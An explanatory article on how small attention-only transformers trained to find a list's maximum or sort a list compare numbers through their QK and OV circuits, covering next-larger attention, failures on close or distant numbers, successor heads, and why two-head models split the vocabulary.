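# How small transformers trained to find a maximum or sort a list compare numbers in their attention scores

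## What are the maximum and sorting models, and where in a transformer can a comparison happen?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and computes, at each position, a number for every symbol that could come next. The symbol with the highest number is the network's prediction. Large language models are transformers, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. Some researchers have trained far smaller transformers, most with a single layer, to find the largest number in a list or to sort a list in ascending order, tasks that take only a few lines of ordinary code. They want to work out the learned method from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a trained network into an algorithm a person can follow.

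Both exercises require comparing numbers, but a transformer has no built-in operation for that. It mostly adds and multiplies, so we have to go through the arithmetic to see where a comparison could happen.

### The two tasks

A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In these models nearly every token stands for an integer, but the network receives it only as an index. Nothing in the input marks the token for 23 as larger than the token for 22, so the model has to learn any ordering it uses.

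In the task max-of-K, the model receives K tokens and should output the largest. With K = 4, the input [20, 23, 22, 19] should give 23. The network computes an output at every position, but only the one at the last position counts, here the position of the 19. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the integers from 0 to 63 and samples each of the four uniformly, so a number may occur more than once. In the example, the model answers correctly if it assigns 23 a higher output value than each of the other 63 tokens.

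The sorting models receive the unsorted list, a separator token (SEP), and then the sorted list, as in [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8]. From SEP onwards, the model should predict the next element at each position: 3 at the SEP, 5 at the 3, and 8 at the 5. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) writes the target as [x, x, x, 3, 5, 8, x], where x marks the positions that training ignores. To sort a new list, one feeds in the list and SEP, then appends each prediction to the input before computing the next.

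A list has only one maximum, but sorting it requires a different answer at each step, determined by the current token.

### Inside one attention head

The first step turns tokens into vectors. An embedding matrix $E$ has one row per vocabulary token, and each row holds $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden size. A second matrix $P$ has one row per position. If $x_i$ is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the place of the $i$-th token, then $x_iE$ picks out that token's row, and the vector at position $i$ is

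$$h_i = x_iE + P_i.$$

So far each position holds only its own token. An attention head moves information between positions. The position that is attending holds the query token, and a position it may attend to holds a key token. Four weight matrices $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ define the head. The first two produce a score for query position $q$ and key position $j$:

$$s_{qj} = \frac{(h_qQ)(h_jK)^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

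Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the vectors $h_qQ$ and $h_jK$. In the max-of-4 models it equals the hidden size, 32. The softmax function then turns one query's scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$a_{qj} = \frac{e^{s_{qj}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{qm}}}.$$

Suppose that for the query token 19, the tokens 20, 23, 22 and 19 have scores of 1, 4, 3 and 0 (invented numbers). The exponentials of these scores are about 2.7, 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 78.4, so the weights are 0.03, 0.70, 0.26 and 0.01. A token that scores one point higher than another gets $e$ times its weight, or about 2.7 times.

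Most of these models use a causal mask, which limits the sum in the denominator to positions up to and including $q$. The mask makes no difference for the maximum, because the last position can attend to the whole list. In the sorting format it removes a shortcut, since without it the SEP position could copy the 3 immediately to its right.

Finally, the head passes each attended vector through $V$ and $O$, takes the average of the results, weighted by attention, and adds it to the vector already at the query position. An unembedding matrix $U$ converts the sum into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the token with the largest logit.

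### Splitting the logits into three parts

A transformer usually follows each attention layer with a second kind of layer, called an MLP. The maximum and sorting models leave it out and are therefore "attention-only". With one such layer and one head, the logits at position $q$ are

$$\ell_q = \sum_j a_{qj}\,h_jVOU \;+\; h_qU.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this way of expanding a small transformer into separate paths. The QK circuit computes the weights $a_{qj}$, which determine where the head attends. The OV circuit, $h_jVOU$, determines how attending to a position affects the logits. The last term, $h_qU$, is the direct path, which carries the query token's own vector to the logits without passing through the head. In a model with two heads, each head has its own attention-weighted sum over positions, and the model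 adds the two sums.

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The attention weights from the first run are stored and held fixed in the second. The logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity is in how it computes the attention weights.

Because every $h_i$ starts from a row of $E$, one can multiply the weight matrices together once and obtain tables with a row and a column for each token. Leaving positions aside for the moment, they are

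$$\text{QK matrix} = \frac{EQK^TE^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{OV matrix} = EVOU, \qquad \text{direct path} = EU.$$

The entry of the QK matrix in row 19 and column 23 is the score that query token 19 gives to key token 23. In the OV matrix, row 23 lists how much full attention to a 23 raises or lowers each logit, and an entry on the diagonal is the effect of a token on its own logit. A head that copies what it attends to has large positive entries there. Row 19 of the direct path lists what a 19 at the query position adds to each logit by itself. (Elhage and colleagues multiply column vectors, so in their paper the same products appear in reverse order.)

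Positions complicate this a little. In max-of-K the query always sits in the last place, so Gross and colleagues add the embedding of that position, $P_{\text{query}}$, to every row of $E$ on the query side. On the key side they add the average position embedding, $P_{\text{avg}}$. With $E_q = E + P_{\text{query}}$ and $\bar E = E + P_{\text{avg}}$, their versions of the three tables are

$$\text{EQKE} = E_qQK^T\bar E^T, \qquad \text{EVOU} = \bar EVOU, \qquad \text{EU} = E_qU,$$

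where EQKE still lacks the division by the square root. Two further matrices, EQKP and PVOU, hold whatever a key's particular place in the list contributes beyond the average. In a sorting model the query moves along the second half of the sequence. Qi and Zhong, who trained three sorting models during a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, therefore computed a separate QK matrix for several query positions, while Urdshals and Urdshals work with the tables that contain no position at all. Their main model also normalises its vectors (layer normalisation), and for such a model the tables hold only up to a scaling that varies with the input.

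### Ranking the keys and comparing them with the query

Not every difference between two entries of the QK matrix affects the model. Take one query and add the same constant $c$ to all of its scores. Its attention weights become

$$\frac{e^{s_{qj}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{qm}+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{s_{qj}}}{e^c\sum_m e^{s_{qm}}}$$
$$= \frac{e^{s_{qj}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{qm}}} = a_{qj},$$

which are the weights it had before. The constant can be different for each query. Since each query token has its own row in the QK matrix, one can shift any row up or down by any amount and the model will behave exactly as it did. Qi and Zhong used this freedom when they plotted their matrices: they shifted each row until its largest entry was 0, which makes the rows easier to read side by side. It also means that a 40 in one row and a 10 in another do not show that the first query attends more strongly. Elhage and colleagues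 list this among the technical difficulties of reading such tables, and they see no clearly right way to normalise the rows. What does affect attention is the difference between two scores in the same row, because $a_{qj}/a_{qm} = e^{s_{qj}-s_{qm}}$.

This has a direct consequence for how a head can compare numbers. Suppose the score splits into a part that depends only on the query token and a part that depends only on the key token:

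$$S(q,k) = f(q) + g(k).$$

The term $f(q)$ is constant within each row, so it cancels in the softmax, and every query ranks the keys in the order of $g$. If $g$ increases with the number, the largest number in the list receives the most attention from any query, and a head that copies will output it. This is enough for max-of-K, and trained maximum models come close to it. In such a model, no entry of the QK matrix compares 23 with 22. Each key's score doesn't depend on the other keys in the list, and the scores for 23 and 22 are first combined in the denominator of the softmax.

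A head that picks out the next element of a sorted list needs a QK matrix with a part that depends jointly on the query and the key. In [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8], the head should score the key 5 above the key 8 when the query token is 3, and 8 above 5 when the query token is 5. With scores of the form $f(q) + g(k)$, the first condition requires $g(5) > g(8)$ and the second requires $g(8) > g(5)$, so no $g$ satisfies both. The softmax cannot supply the joint part because it receives only the scores. Many sorting models learn next-larger attention, in which a token attends to the smallest listed number above it, and this pattern requires the joint part.

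The argument assumes that attention alone selects the answer. The direct path is a partial way around this, because its table also has the current token on one side, so it could lower the logit of every number up to and including the current one. A head that always preferred small numbers, whatever the query, could then sort in principle. At the 5, it would attend mostly to the 3s, the direct path would cancel the logits of 3 and 5, and 8 would remain. But the small numbers would take most of the attention, leaving only small differences between the logits of the numbers still to come. The direct path also has no access to the list, and a transformer with no attention layer has only the direct path. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, by MatthewBaggins, examines such zero-layer models on the sorting task alongside models with attention.

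### Why researchers study models this small

Part of the reason is the size of the tables. Elhage and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. With the 64 numbers of the max-of-4 task, it has 4,096, few enough to show in one picture. The task also has only $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, each with a known answer, so a computer can check any proposed explanation against every case. Leaving out the MLP layers is a more serious limitation. Elhage and colleagues did so partly because they had much less success understanding those layers, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work.

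Urdshals and Urdshals give a different justification, the universality hypothesis, which is the idea that networks of very different sizes tend to form some of the same internal structures. On this view, a sorting model is useful as a fruit fly is to a biologist. One still has to check, for each structure, whether it recurs in a language model.

Much of the activity goes back to lists of exercises. Neel Nanda, one of the authors of the 2021 framework paper, published a collection of 200 concrete open problems in the field. Its section on algorithmic tasks, of which *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems* is a short catalogue, includes sorting lists of fixed length, sorting lists of variable length, and taking the minimum or maximum of two integers, all rated as beginner problems. Nanda recommended such tasks mainly as a place to start and to practise, and was more enthusiastic about some other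 parts of the collection. Qi and Zhong name the collection as their inspiration. (A much broader survey, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, again with Nanda among its authors, covers the field as a whole.)

Later in 2023, Callum McDougall began publishing a small trained model each month for others to reverse-engineer, in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023), a companion to the ARENA course materials. The October model sorted lists, and Urdshals and Urdshals reused its design in their experiments. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* follow McDougall's example, and the April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), supplied two attention-only models that output a maximum. Each number is one token in the easier model but two in the harder one, for the tens and the ones, so the harder model has to combine two digits before it can compare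 numbers.

The table lists the main models. The vocabulary column leaves out separators and other marker tokens, and a dash means the puzzle page gives no figure.

| Task | Numbers in the vocabulary | List length | Layers and heads | Hidden size | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0–63 | 4 | 1 layer, 1 head | 32 | Gross and colleagues, June 2024 |
| Maximum | 0–9 | – | 1 layer | – | Bau Lab, April 2026 |
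| Maximum, numbers written as two digits | 0–99 | – | 2 layers | – | Bau Lab, April 2026 |
| Sorting, repeats allowed | 0–9 | 10 | 1 layer, 1 head | 56 | Qi and Zhong, January 2023 |
| Sorting, distinct numbers | 0–14 | 10 | 1 layer, 1 head | 56 | Qi and Zhong, January 2023 |
| Sorting, no causal mask, repeats allowed | 0–9 | 1 to 10 | 1 layer, 1 head | 56 | Qi and Zhong, January 2023 |
| Sorting, distinct numbers | 0–50 | 10 | 1 layer, 2 heads of size 48 | 96 | Urdshals and Urdshals, January 2025 |
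| Sorting, distinct numbers | varied | varied | 1 layer, 1 or more heads | varied | MatthewBaggins, undated |

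## How does a sorting model attend to the next larger token?

A model can't sort a list if its attention scores rank the numbers the same way for every query, because each query needs a different highest-scoring key. The scores have to depend on the query and the key together, but not every such dependence sorts correctly. Two invented score tables show where the simplest attempt fails and what a working QK matrix has to look like.

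### The shape of a working QK matrix

The rank of a table is the smallest number of products $u(q)\,v(k)$ that add up to it, where $u$ depends only on the query token and $v$ only on the key token. A head's score is a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ such products, so the rank of its QK matrix can't exceed the head dimension. A fixed ranking needs only one product, and the QK matrices of the maximum models are close to rank 1.

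Suppose a head gives its highest score to the key exactly one above the query, and lower scores the further a key lies from that point:

$$-(k-q-1)^2 = 2(q+1)\,k \;-\; k^2 \;-\; (q+1)^2.$$

The last term is constant for each query, so it cancels in the softmax. Each of the other two terms is a function of the query times a function of the key, so the rank is two. A head could compute this score in two dimensions, with query vectors $(2(q+1),\,1)$ and key vectors $(k,\,-k^2)$.

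However, this score fails to sort some lists. If the query is 3 and the list contains 3 and 7 but nothing in between, the key 3 scores $-1$ and the key 7 scores $-9$, so the head attends to the 3 and the model outputs 3 again. The current number is always in the context, one step below the peak, so the score works only if the next number is exactly one larger. A difference of two gives a tie. Moving the peak up to $q+3$ creates the opposite error. With query 3 and keys 4 and 6, the head would skip the 4.

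What sorting needs is a one-sided table, with low scores at and below the query, the highest score just above it, and falling scores from there on. For example:

$$S(q,k) = \begin{cases} -(k-q) & \text{if } k > q \\ -10 & \text{if } k \le q. \end{cases}$$

For the query 3, the two tables give these scores:

| Key token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided score | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −16 |
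| One-sided score | −10 | −10 | −10 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

Now 7 scores six points higher than 3, and 4 scores higher than both if it is in the list. The low scores also reduce attention to the output written so far. When the query is the second 5 in [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8], the context contains 3 and 5 twice, once in the unsorted list and once after SEP. All four copies are at or below the query, so they score low, and 8 is the only larger number in the context.

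The sharp step at the query requires many dimensions. We can write $S$ as $(q-k)$ minus a table that is zero wherever $k>q$ and has 10 on its diagonal. The first part has rank two, and the second has full rank because it is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal. With $N$ numbers in the vocabulary, $S$ therefore has rank at least $N-2$, whatever constants we add to its rows. A trained head doesn't need to reproduce this exact table, since it only has to put the keys in the right order by wide enough margins, and a smoother table of lower rank may do that.

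The one-sided table fails when the next larger number is too far from the query. If the query is 3 and the next larger number is 14, the 14 scores $-11$, which is below the floor of $-10$, so the head attends to the 3. If the score falls by $m$ for each step above the query, down to a floor of $-B$, the head can find the next larger number only when it is less than $B/m$ above the query. That number gets $e^{m\delta}$ times the attention of the one after it, where $\delta$ is the gap between the two. A larger $m$ therefore separates close numbers better but makes the score reach the floor at a smaller gap. The trained models make both kinds of error, sometimes failing to separate close numbers and sometimes missing the next number when the gap is large.

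### Three models trained on lists without repeats

Qi and Zhong ran the most complete check, on the smallest task. They trained a model with one head and about 15,000 parameters to sort ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14, and it correctly sorted all $\binom{15}{10} = 3{,}003$ possible sets. They did not test every ordering of each set, which would take about 10.9 billion inputs. But they also found that a key's position barely changes its score, so the model seems unlikely to fail on an untested ordering.

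The model could have reached high accuracy by memorising, because its training on about 5,000 batches of 1,024 lists (some five million lists) probably included every sorted sequence many times. Qi and Zhong therefore examined the weights to see which method it uses. They computed the QK matrix at several query positions and found it "upper-triangular" at each. With queries as rows and keys as columns, the high scores lie to the right of the diagonal, where the key is larger than the query, and they roughly decrease as the key grows. The OV matrix has its largest values on the diagonal, so each number raises its own logit most. Together, the two matrices give a simple procedure in which the model ignores every number up to the current one and copies the smallest that remains.

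Position affects the scores only slightly. Later query positions favor larger numbers, which fits the task because the last outputs are always large, but the effect is too small to disturb the triangular pattern. Qi and Zhong's analysis is a reading of plotted tables backed by the test on all 3,003 sets, although they call it a full proof. The pattern in the tables also has an exception for large gaps. The procedure requires distinct numbers. If a list may contain 5 twice, the right answer after a 5 can be another 5, which the filter excludes.

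Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly found the same pattern in the same month, January 2023, in a research sprint project submitted as MatthewBaggins. Their one-layer models sort fixed-length lists of distinct tokens. The head attends to tokens in the unsorted list that are greater than the current one, with more weight on those closer in the ordering. Bagiński and Kolly saw this most clearly in models with one head, while models with more heads learned more complicated algorithms. They also varied the list length and vocabulary size, so the pattern isn't limited to a single trained model. The project was short, and both described themselves as beginners. The sprint's three raters ranked it third among the entries for mechanistic interpretability and twelfth for generality.

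Callum McDougall set the third model as his October 2023 challenge. It has one layer with two heads, and he trained it with layer normalisation and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the second half of the sequence, its heads use next-larger attention and copy the number they attend to. At the SEP token, they attend to the smallest number in the list, so SEP behaves like a query lower than every number. The two heads split the numbers between them, and each follows the same rule for its share.

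Urdshals and Urdshals retrained this design on lists of ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50 and reported 100% accuracy. That figure covers a much smaller share of the possible inputs than Qi and Zhong's 100%, because Qi and Zhong tested every possible input to their model. Ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50 can form about 12.8 billion sets, which is too many to test, and the training data held 150,000 lists. One therefore has to search for failures deliberately. McDougall's challenge asked participants to find adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make the model fail, and to explain why they work.

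### When the numbers are close together

Urdshals and Urdshals explain how the slope of the attention scores matters using a list that contains 10, 12 and 15. When 10 is the current token, the head has to prefer 12 to 15. If the scores in row 10 fall in a straight line and the OV matrix copies 12 and 15 equally strongly, the outcome depends on the difference between their scores, which is three times the drop from one number to the next. For 12 and 13, the difference would be a single drop, and a small irregularity in the learned table could reverse the order. Such small differences are common, since about a fifth of the gaps between neighboring numbers equal one in a sorted list of ten distinct numbers drawn at random from 0 to 50.

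In McDougall's model, if $x < y < z$ are close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model still predicts $y$. A participant in the challenge who signed as Vlad K noticed this and found that the OV matrix explains why. Attending to a number raises that number's logit a lot, raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers a little, and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose the current token is 20, the list contains both 21 and 22, and the head gives 45% of its attention to 21 and 55% to 22.

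| Attention | Change in the logit of 21 | Change in the logit of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| All on 21 | +10 | −3 |
| All on 22 | +3 | +10 |
| 45% on 21, 55% on 22 | 4.5 + 1.65 = 6.15 | 5.5 − 1.35 = 4.15 |

The model predicts 21 by a margin of two, although 22 received more attention. With these values, the model predicts 21 whenever 21 gets more than 35% of the attention the two share. The attention score for 22 can therefore exceed the score for 21 by up to $\ln(13/7)$, or about 0.6, without changing the answer. If the OV matrix only copied each number, 21 would need more than half of the shared attention. The current token, 20, also gets a small boost from both neighbours, but it never gets the large boost that comes from being attended to.

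The asymmetry is useful because the head mostly errs by attending to numbers that are too large, and the OV matrix corrects for this by shifting the prediction downwards. Low scores at and below the query keep the head from attending to numbers that are too small. Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a version with one head, and stripes appeared beside the diagonal of its OV matrix late in training, but they did not test whether these stripes make the same correction.

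Attention to several larger numbers at once also turns up in models of a different design. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with MLPs, mostly on lists of 16 distinct numbers. Depending on the random starting weights, some of the trained models sorted just as well after the researchers removed the attention in the second layer. These "single-stage" models rely on one attention head, as the models above do. (The others use both layers.)

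In a single-stage model, each number attends most strongly to the next larger one in the unsorted list and partly to numbers beyond it. At the training length, about 3.6 keys on average each receive more than 4% of the attention. The model can still predict correctly when the most attended key is not the right answer. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that attention in their models only picks out a set of candidates, and the MLPs and the unembedding then choose among them. McDougall's model has no MLP, and the columns of its OV matrix are enough to choose between two candidates.

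The correction has limits, since Gatmiry and colleagues found that their single-stage models could not sort shuffled runs of consecutive integers, in which every gap is one. The errors depend on the length of the training lists. With a vocabulary of 256 numbers, single-stage models trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the predictions right on fully consecutive lists of that length, while models trained on lists of 64 got all of them right. The chance that 32 numbers drawn at random from 256 form a consecutive run is around $10^{-39}$, so no model trained on lists of 32 had trained on such a run. Longer lists pack the numbers more tightly, so the training data contains more small gaps.

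### When the next number is far away

McDougall's model fails outright on large jumps between consecutive numbers in the sorted list. Such jumps are rare in its training data because the lists are random selections without repeats. For ten numbers from 0 to 50, about one jump in 200 is 20 or more, and about one in 20,000 is 30 or more.

Urdshals and Urdshals measured the effect in their retrained version by dividing the QK matrices into regions and computing the model's average loss in each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In the five regions next to the diagonal, where the key is not far above the query, the loss is between 0.02 and 0.04, which corresponds to a typical probability of 96% or more. Three regions further out apply only to large gaps, and their losses are 0.30, 0.58 and 0.62. The highest loss corresponds to a probability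 of about 54%. Together these three regions account for only about 0.9% of the predictions in training, so their higher losses barely affect an average over random lists.

The attention scores are also less orderly in the three outer regions. Next to the diagonal, they fall as the key grows, as they should. In one outer region they are flat on average, and in another they rise, so larger keys tend to get more attention than smaller ones. In the third they fall normally but the loss is still 0.58, so the lack of a downward slope can't fully explain the high loss. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the disorder to weak training pressure, since the training data almost never fall in these regions and the model gains little from sorting well there.

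In Qi and Zhong's model, the exception is that, for a query $q$, the key $q$ itself scores higher than the keys from $q+6$ upwards. This is harmless for keys seven or more above the query, because each list omits only five of the fifteen numbers, so the next number is at most six larger than the current one. A key exactly six above the query can be the next number in nine of the 3,003 possible sets, those that contain every number from 0 to some $x$ and from $x+6$ to 14. The model had its highest loss on an ordering of one of these sets, [0, 6, 7, …, 14].

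It sorted all nine correctly anyway. Qi and Zhong think the likely reason is that all nine occurred in training. This would explain why training fixed the problem, but not which weights fix it. After the first output in that list, the context holds two copies of 0, each with a higher score than the 6, so copying what the head attends to should produce another 0. The direct path might prevent this. With a 0 at the query position, it could lower the logit of 0 enough for 6 to have the highest logit despite getting less attention. Gatmiry and colleagues may have seen something related. They left out position embeddings partly because, in early experiments, models with them had each token attend to itself and needed this attention to predict accurately.

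Qi and Zhong could list every large gap in their model's inputs, while Gatmiry and colleagues varied the gap systematically. They trained models on list lengths from 4 to 64 with the vocabulary fixed at 256, so the average gap fell from about 51 in the shortest lists to about 4 in the longest. They then tested the models on lists with a single empty stretch and scored only the prediction that had to jump across it. Every model predicted correctly up to some gap size, always at least 15, and failed abruptly beyond it. This limit shrank as the training lists got longer.

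Together with the results on consecutive runs, this shows the same trade-off as the one-sided table. Longer training lists make models better at separating close neighbours but worse at large jumps. We would also expect failure to be abrupt when the next number's score drops below the floor. The match is only suggestive, because the table leaves out these models' MLPs and Gatmiry and colleagues don't measure a floor. They explain the result by the gaps each model saw in training. The two explanations are compatible, since the training data would determine how steep the scores become, and the steepness would determine which gaps the model can't handle.

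### Successor heads in language models

Large language models contain attention heads that perform a similar-sounding task. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

Gould and colleagues define a successor head by its OV matrix, which they compute after passing the token embeddings through the model's first MLP. For each token in eight ordered families, such as the numbers up to 200, days, months and letters, they check whether attending to it raises the logit of its successor more than that of any other member of the family. A head that passes for more than half of the tokens counts as a successor head. The test does not measure where the head attends.

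A sorting head compares numbers with its QK matrix, and its OV matrix mostly copies the token it attends to. In the list [8, 3, 5], a sorting head with 3 as its query attends to the 5 and raises the logit of 5, so its answer depends on which other numbers are present. A successor head instead stores the order of the numbers in its OV matrix, so it needs only the token it attends to. If that token is 3, it raises the logit of 4, even though 4 isn't in the list.

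Sorting heads and successor heads also seem to represent numbers differently. Gould and colleagues found that the feature that matters most to a successor head is usually shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 13, 23 and 93. This feature helps with adding one, but by itself it doesn't show which of two numbers is larger. On a list of consecutive numbers such as [5, 3, 4], both kinds of head would give the same answers after the first output, except at the end of the list, so telling them apart by their predictions requires lists with gaps.

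## Why do sorting models with two heads divide the work as they do?

In Callum McDougall's sorting model, the two heads divide the numbers unevenly, with one handling roughly 28 to 37 and the other handling most of the rest. Models with a single head also learn to sort, so sorting doesn't require this division. Urdshals and Urdshals retrained McDougall's design many times, on different kinds of lists, to find out when the division appears and what causes it.

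### Three ways to use two heads

Their baseline model keeps his design and sorts ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. They tracked the diagonals of its OV matrices through training. A positive entry on a diagonal means that the head copies the number, and a negative one means that it lowers the number's logit.

In about the first hundred training steps, the loss falls steeply and both diagonals begin to turn positive. The loss then levels off while the heads copy partly overlapping sets of numbers. After that, the heads separate until each copies its own unbroken ranges, a state called vocabulary-splitting, and the loss on lists like those in training falls a little further.

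*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar progression in a different task, where all heads first focus on the statistically most important positions and then specialise in different patterns.

The outcome changed when Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same design on numbers that lie closer together. They took random lists and removed those with the widest gaps until the mean list gap fell from 4.7 to 2.2. The heads again began to split the vocabulary, but one head's ranges kept shrinking until its whole OV diagonal was negative, while the other head copied every number. Both heads attend to much the same tokens, so one lowers the logits that the other raises, which is called copy-suppression. On still more uniform lists, one head's matrices shrink to a tiny fraction of the other's size, and the model sorts with one head.

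Models with three or four heads still divide the vocabulary between only two of them, and any other head ends up copying or suppressing the whole vocabulary. The three-head model splits the vocabulary three ways at one point in training, but the third head covers only a small range and later switches to suppression.

### Is the divided model simpler?

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that vocabulary-splitting is a simpler solution than two overlapping heads. Their evidence is the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how broad the region of low loss is around the trained weights.

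Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient $\lambda$ by how fast this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

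Two models with only two weights each illustrate this. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$. Halving $\epsilon$ removes half of the disc but only about 16% of the other region. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so specifying a good one takes less precision. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that "simpler" here means a smaller coefficient, not fewer parameters.

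Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer. The usual estimator makes small random changes to the weights, keeps them near $w^*$, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\text{average loss near } w^* - \text{loss at } w^*\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Urdshals and Urdshals set $n$ to 512, their batch size, which makes the factor in front about 82.

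In the baseline model, the estimate rises during the initial learning, stays fairly constant while the heads overlap, and falls as they split. It also falls in a model trained without weight decay. The paper concludes from this that networks may tend toward simpler solutions even when nothing in the training setup explicitly encourages them.

The fall in the learning coefficient does show that small changes to the weights hurt the divided model less than the overlapping one. The loss falls over the same period, so the model isn't simply getting worse. A cruder measure of complexity, the summed ranks of the QK and OV matrices, doesn't separate the two cases. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed layer normalisation, the ranks collapsed early in training, while accuracy was only 20%. The learning coefficient fell much later, as the heads split the vocabulary.

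It is less clear that splitting causes the fall. The estimate also drops slightly in a model with one head, which has nothing to split, and it shows no corresponding change when the third head of the three-head model switches to suppression. The experiment without weight decay also leaves other influences in place. Lau and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches and stronger momentum each went with a lower coefficient in an image classifier, so a preference for low coefficients could come from the optimiser.

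A lower coefficient also doesn't mean that the model sorts a wider variety of lists. During splitting, the baseline model's loss fell on ordinary lists but not on closely packed ones. The copy-suppression model has a much lower coefficient than the baseline model but does considerably worse on lists it wasn't trained on. This comparison is weak, because Urdshals and Urdshals computed the two estimates on different data and with different sampling settings. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context, since the true values are unknown for most networks.

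*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that the estimator measures something real. It compared the estimates with how far language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters could be compressed before their loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress.

### Close neighbours need steep scores

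A low coefficient doesn't explain why the heads settle on ranges of a particular size. For this, Urdshals and Urdshals turn to the attention scores. Their "QK gradient" is the average drop in score per number to the right of the diagonal in the QK matrix. For a region of the matrix in which every row runs from column $j$ to column $k$, it is

$$\nabla = \text{average over rows } i \text{ of } \frac{s_{i,j} - s_{i,k}}{k-j}.$$

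They compute this only for keys that the head copies, since its scores for other keys hardly affect the sorting. To get one number for the whole model, they weight each region by its share of the training predictions and divide by the average size of the entries in the QK matrices.

In their example with 10, 12 and 15, where 10 is the current token, the score for 12 is higher than the score for 15 by three times this gradient. Suppose the scores in a row can drop by a total of 20 points across a head's range (an invented figure).

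| Width of the range | Drop per number | Lead of 12 over 15 | Share of their joint attention on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 numbers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 10 numbers | 2 | 6 | 99.8% |

The narrower range separates the two numbers almost completely. If the list contained 12 and 13 instead, 12 would lead by only 2 points and get about 88% of the same head's attention. Restoring the 6-point lead would require a range about a third as wide. Smaller gaps between list numbers therefore require steeper scores, and because the total drop in score is limited, steeper scores require narrower ranges. Two heads can provide narrower ranges by taking alternate stretches of the vocabulary.

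The trained baseline model partly fits this picture. Urdshals and Urdshals report the share of predictions, the loss and the gradient for each region. In randomly drawn lists, those shares match a split where one head copies the numbers 0–4, 19–31 and 46–50 and the other copies 5–18 and 32–45.

| Next number | Current number | Share of predictions | Mean loss | QK gradient (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
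| 0–4 | any smaller | 3.3% | 0.039 | 8.2 |
| 5–18 | any smaller | 27.0% | 0.031 | 4.3 |
| 19–31 | 5 or above | 28.0% | 0.037 | 3.6 |
| 32–45 | 19 or above | 30.1% | 0.033 | 2.6 |
| 46–50 | 32 or above | 10.7% | 0.022 | 7.4 |
| 19–31 | 0–4 | 0.25% | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 32–45 | 18 or below | 0.41% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 46–50 | 31 or below | 0.24% | 0.30 | −3.3 |

In the five common regions, the scores fall about twice as fast over the ranges of five numbers as over the ranges of 13 or 14. But the steeper regions don't have consistently lower losses, and the steepest has the highest loss of the five. The last three rows cover the rare large jumps, on which the model sorts poorly.

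Across models with different list lengths and vocabulary sizes, Urdshals and Urdshals found that the QK gradient multiplied by the mean list gap hardly changes. For $k$ distinct numbers drawn at random from a vocabulary of $N$, the mean gap is $(N+1)/(k+1)$, or $52/11 \approx 4.7$ for the baseline. It falls to about 2.5 for lists of 20 and rises to about 18.4 for a vocabulary of 201. On their fitted line, the product is about 0.48 at a mean gap of 2.5 and 0.54 at a mean gap of 18. The width of the ranges grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

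A model may steepen its scores until the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the right number, after which further steepening barely lowers the loss. This argument assumes that every gap equals the mean, every row is a straight line, all rows within a region are equally common, and the OV matrix copies all numbers in a range equally strongly. In McDougall's model, the OV matrix also corrects for some attention to the wrong neighbour, so good sorting doesn't depend only on how steep the scores are.

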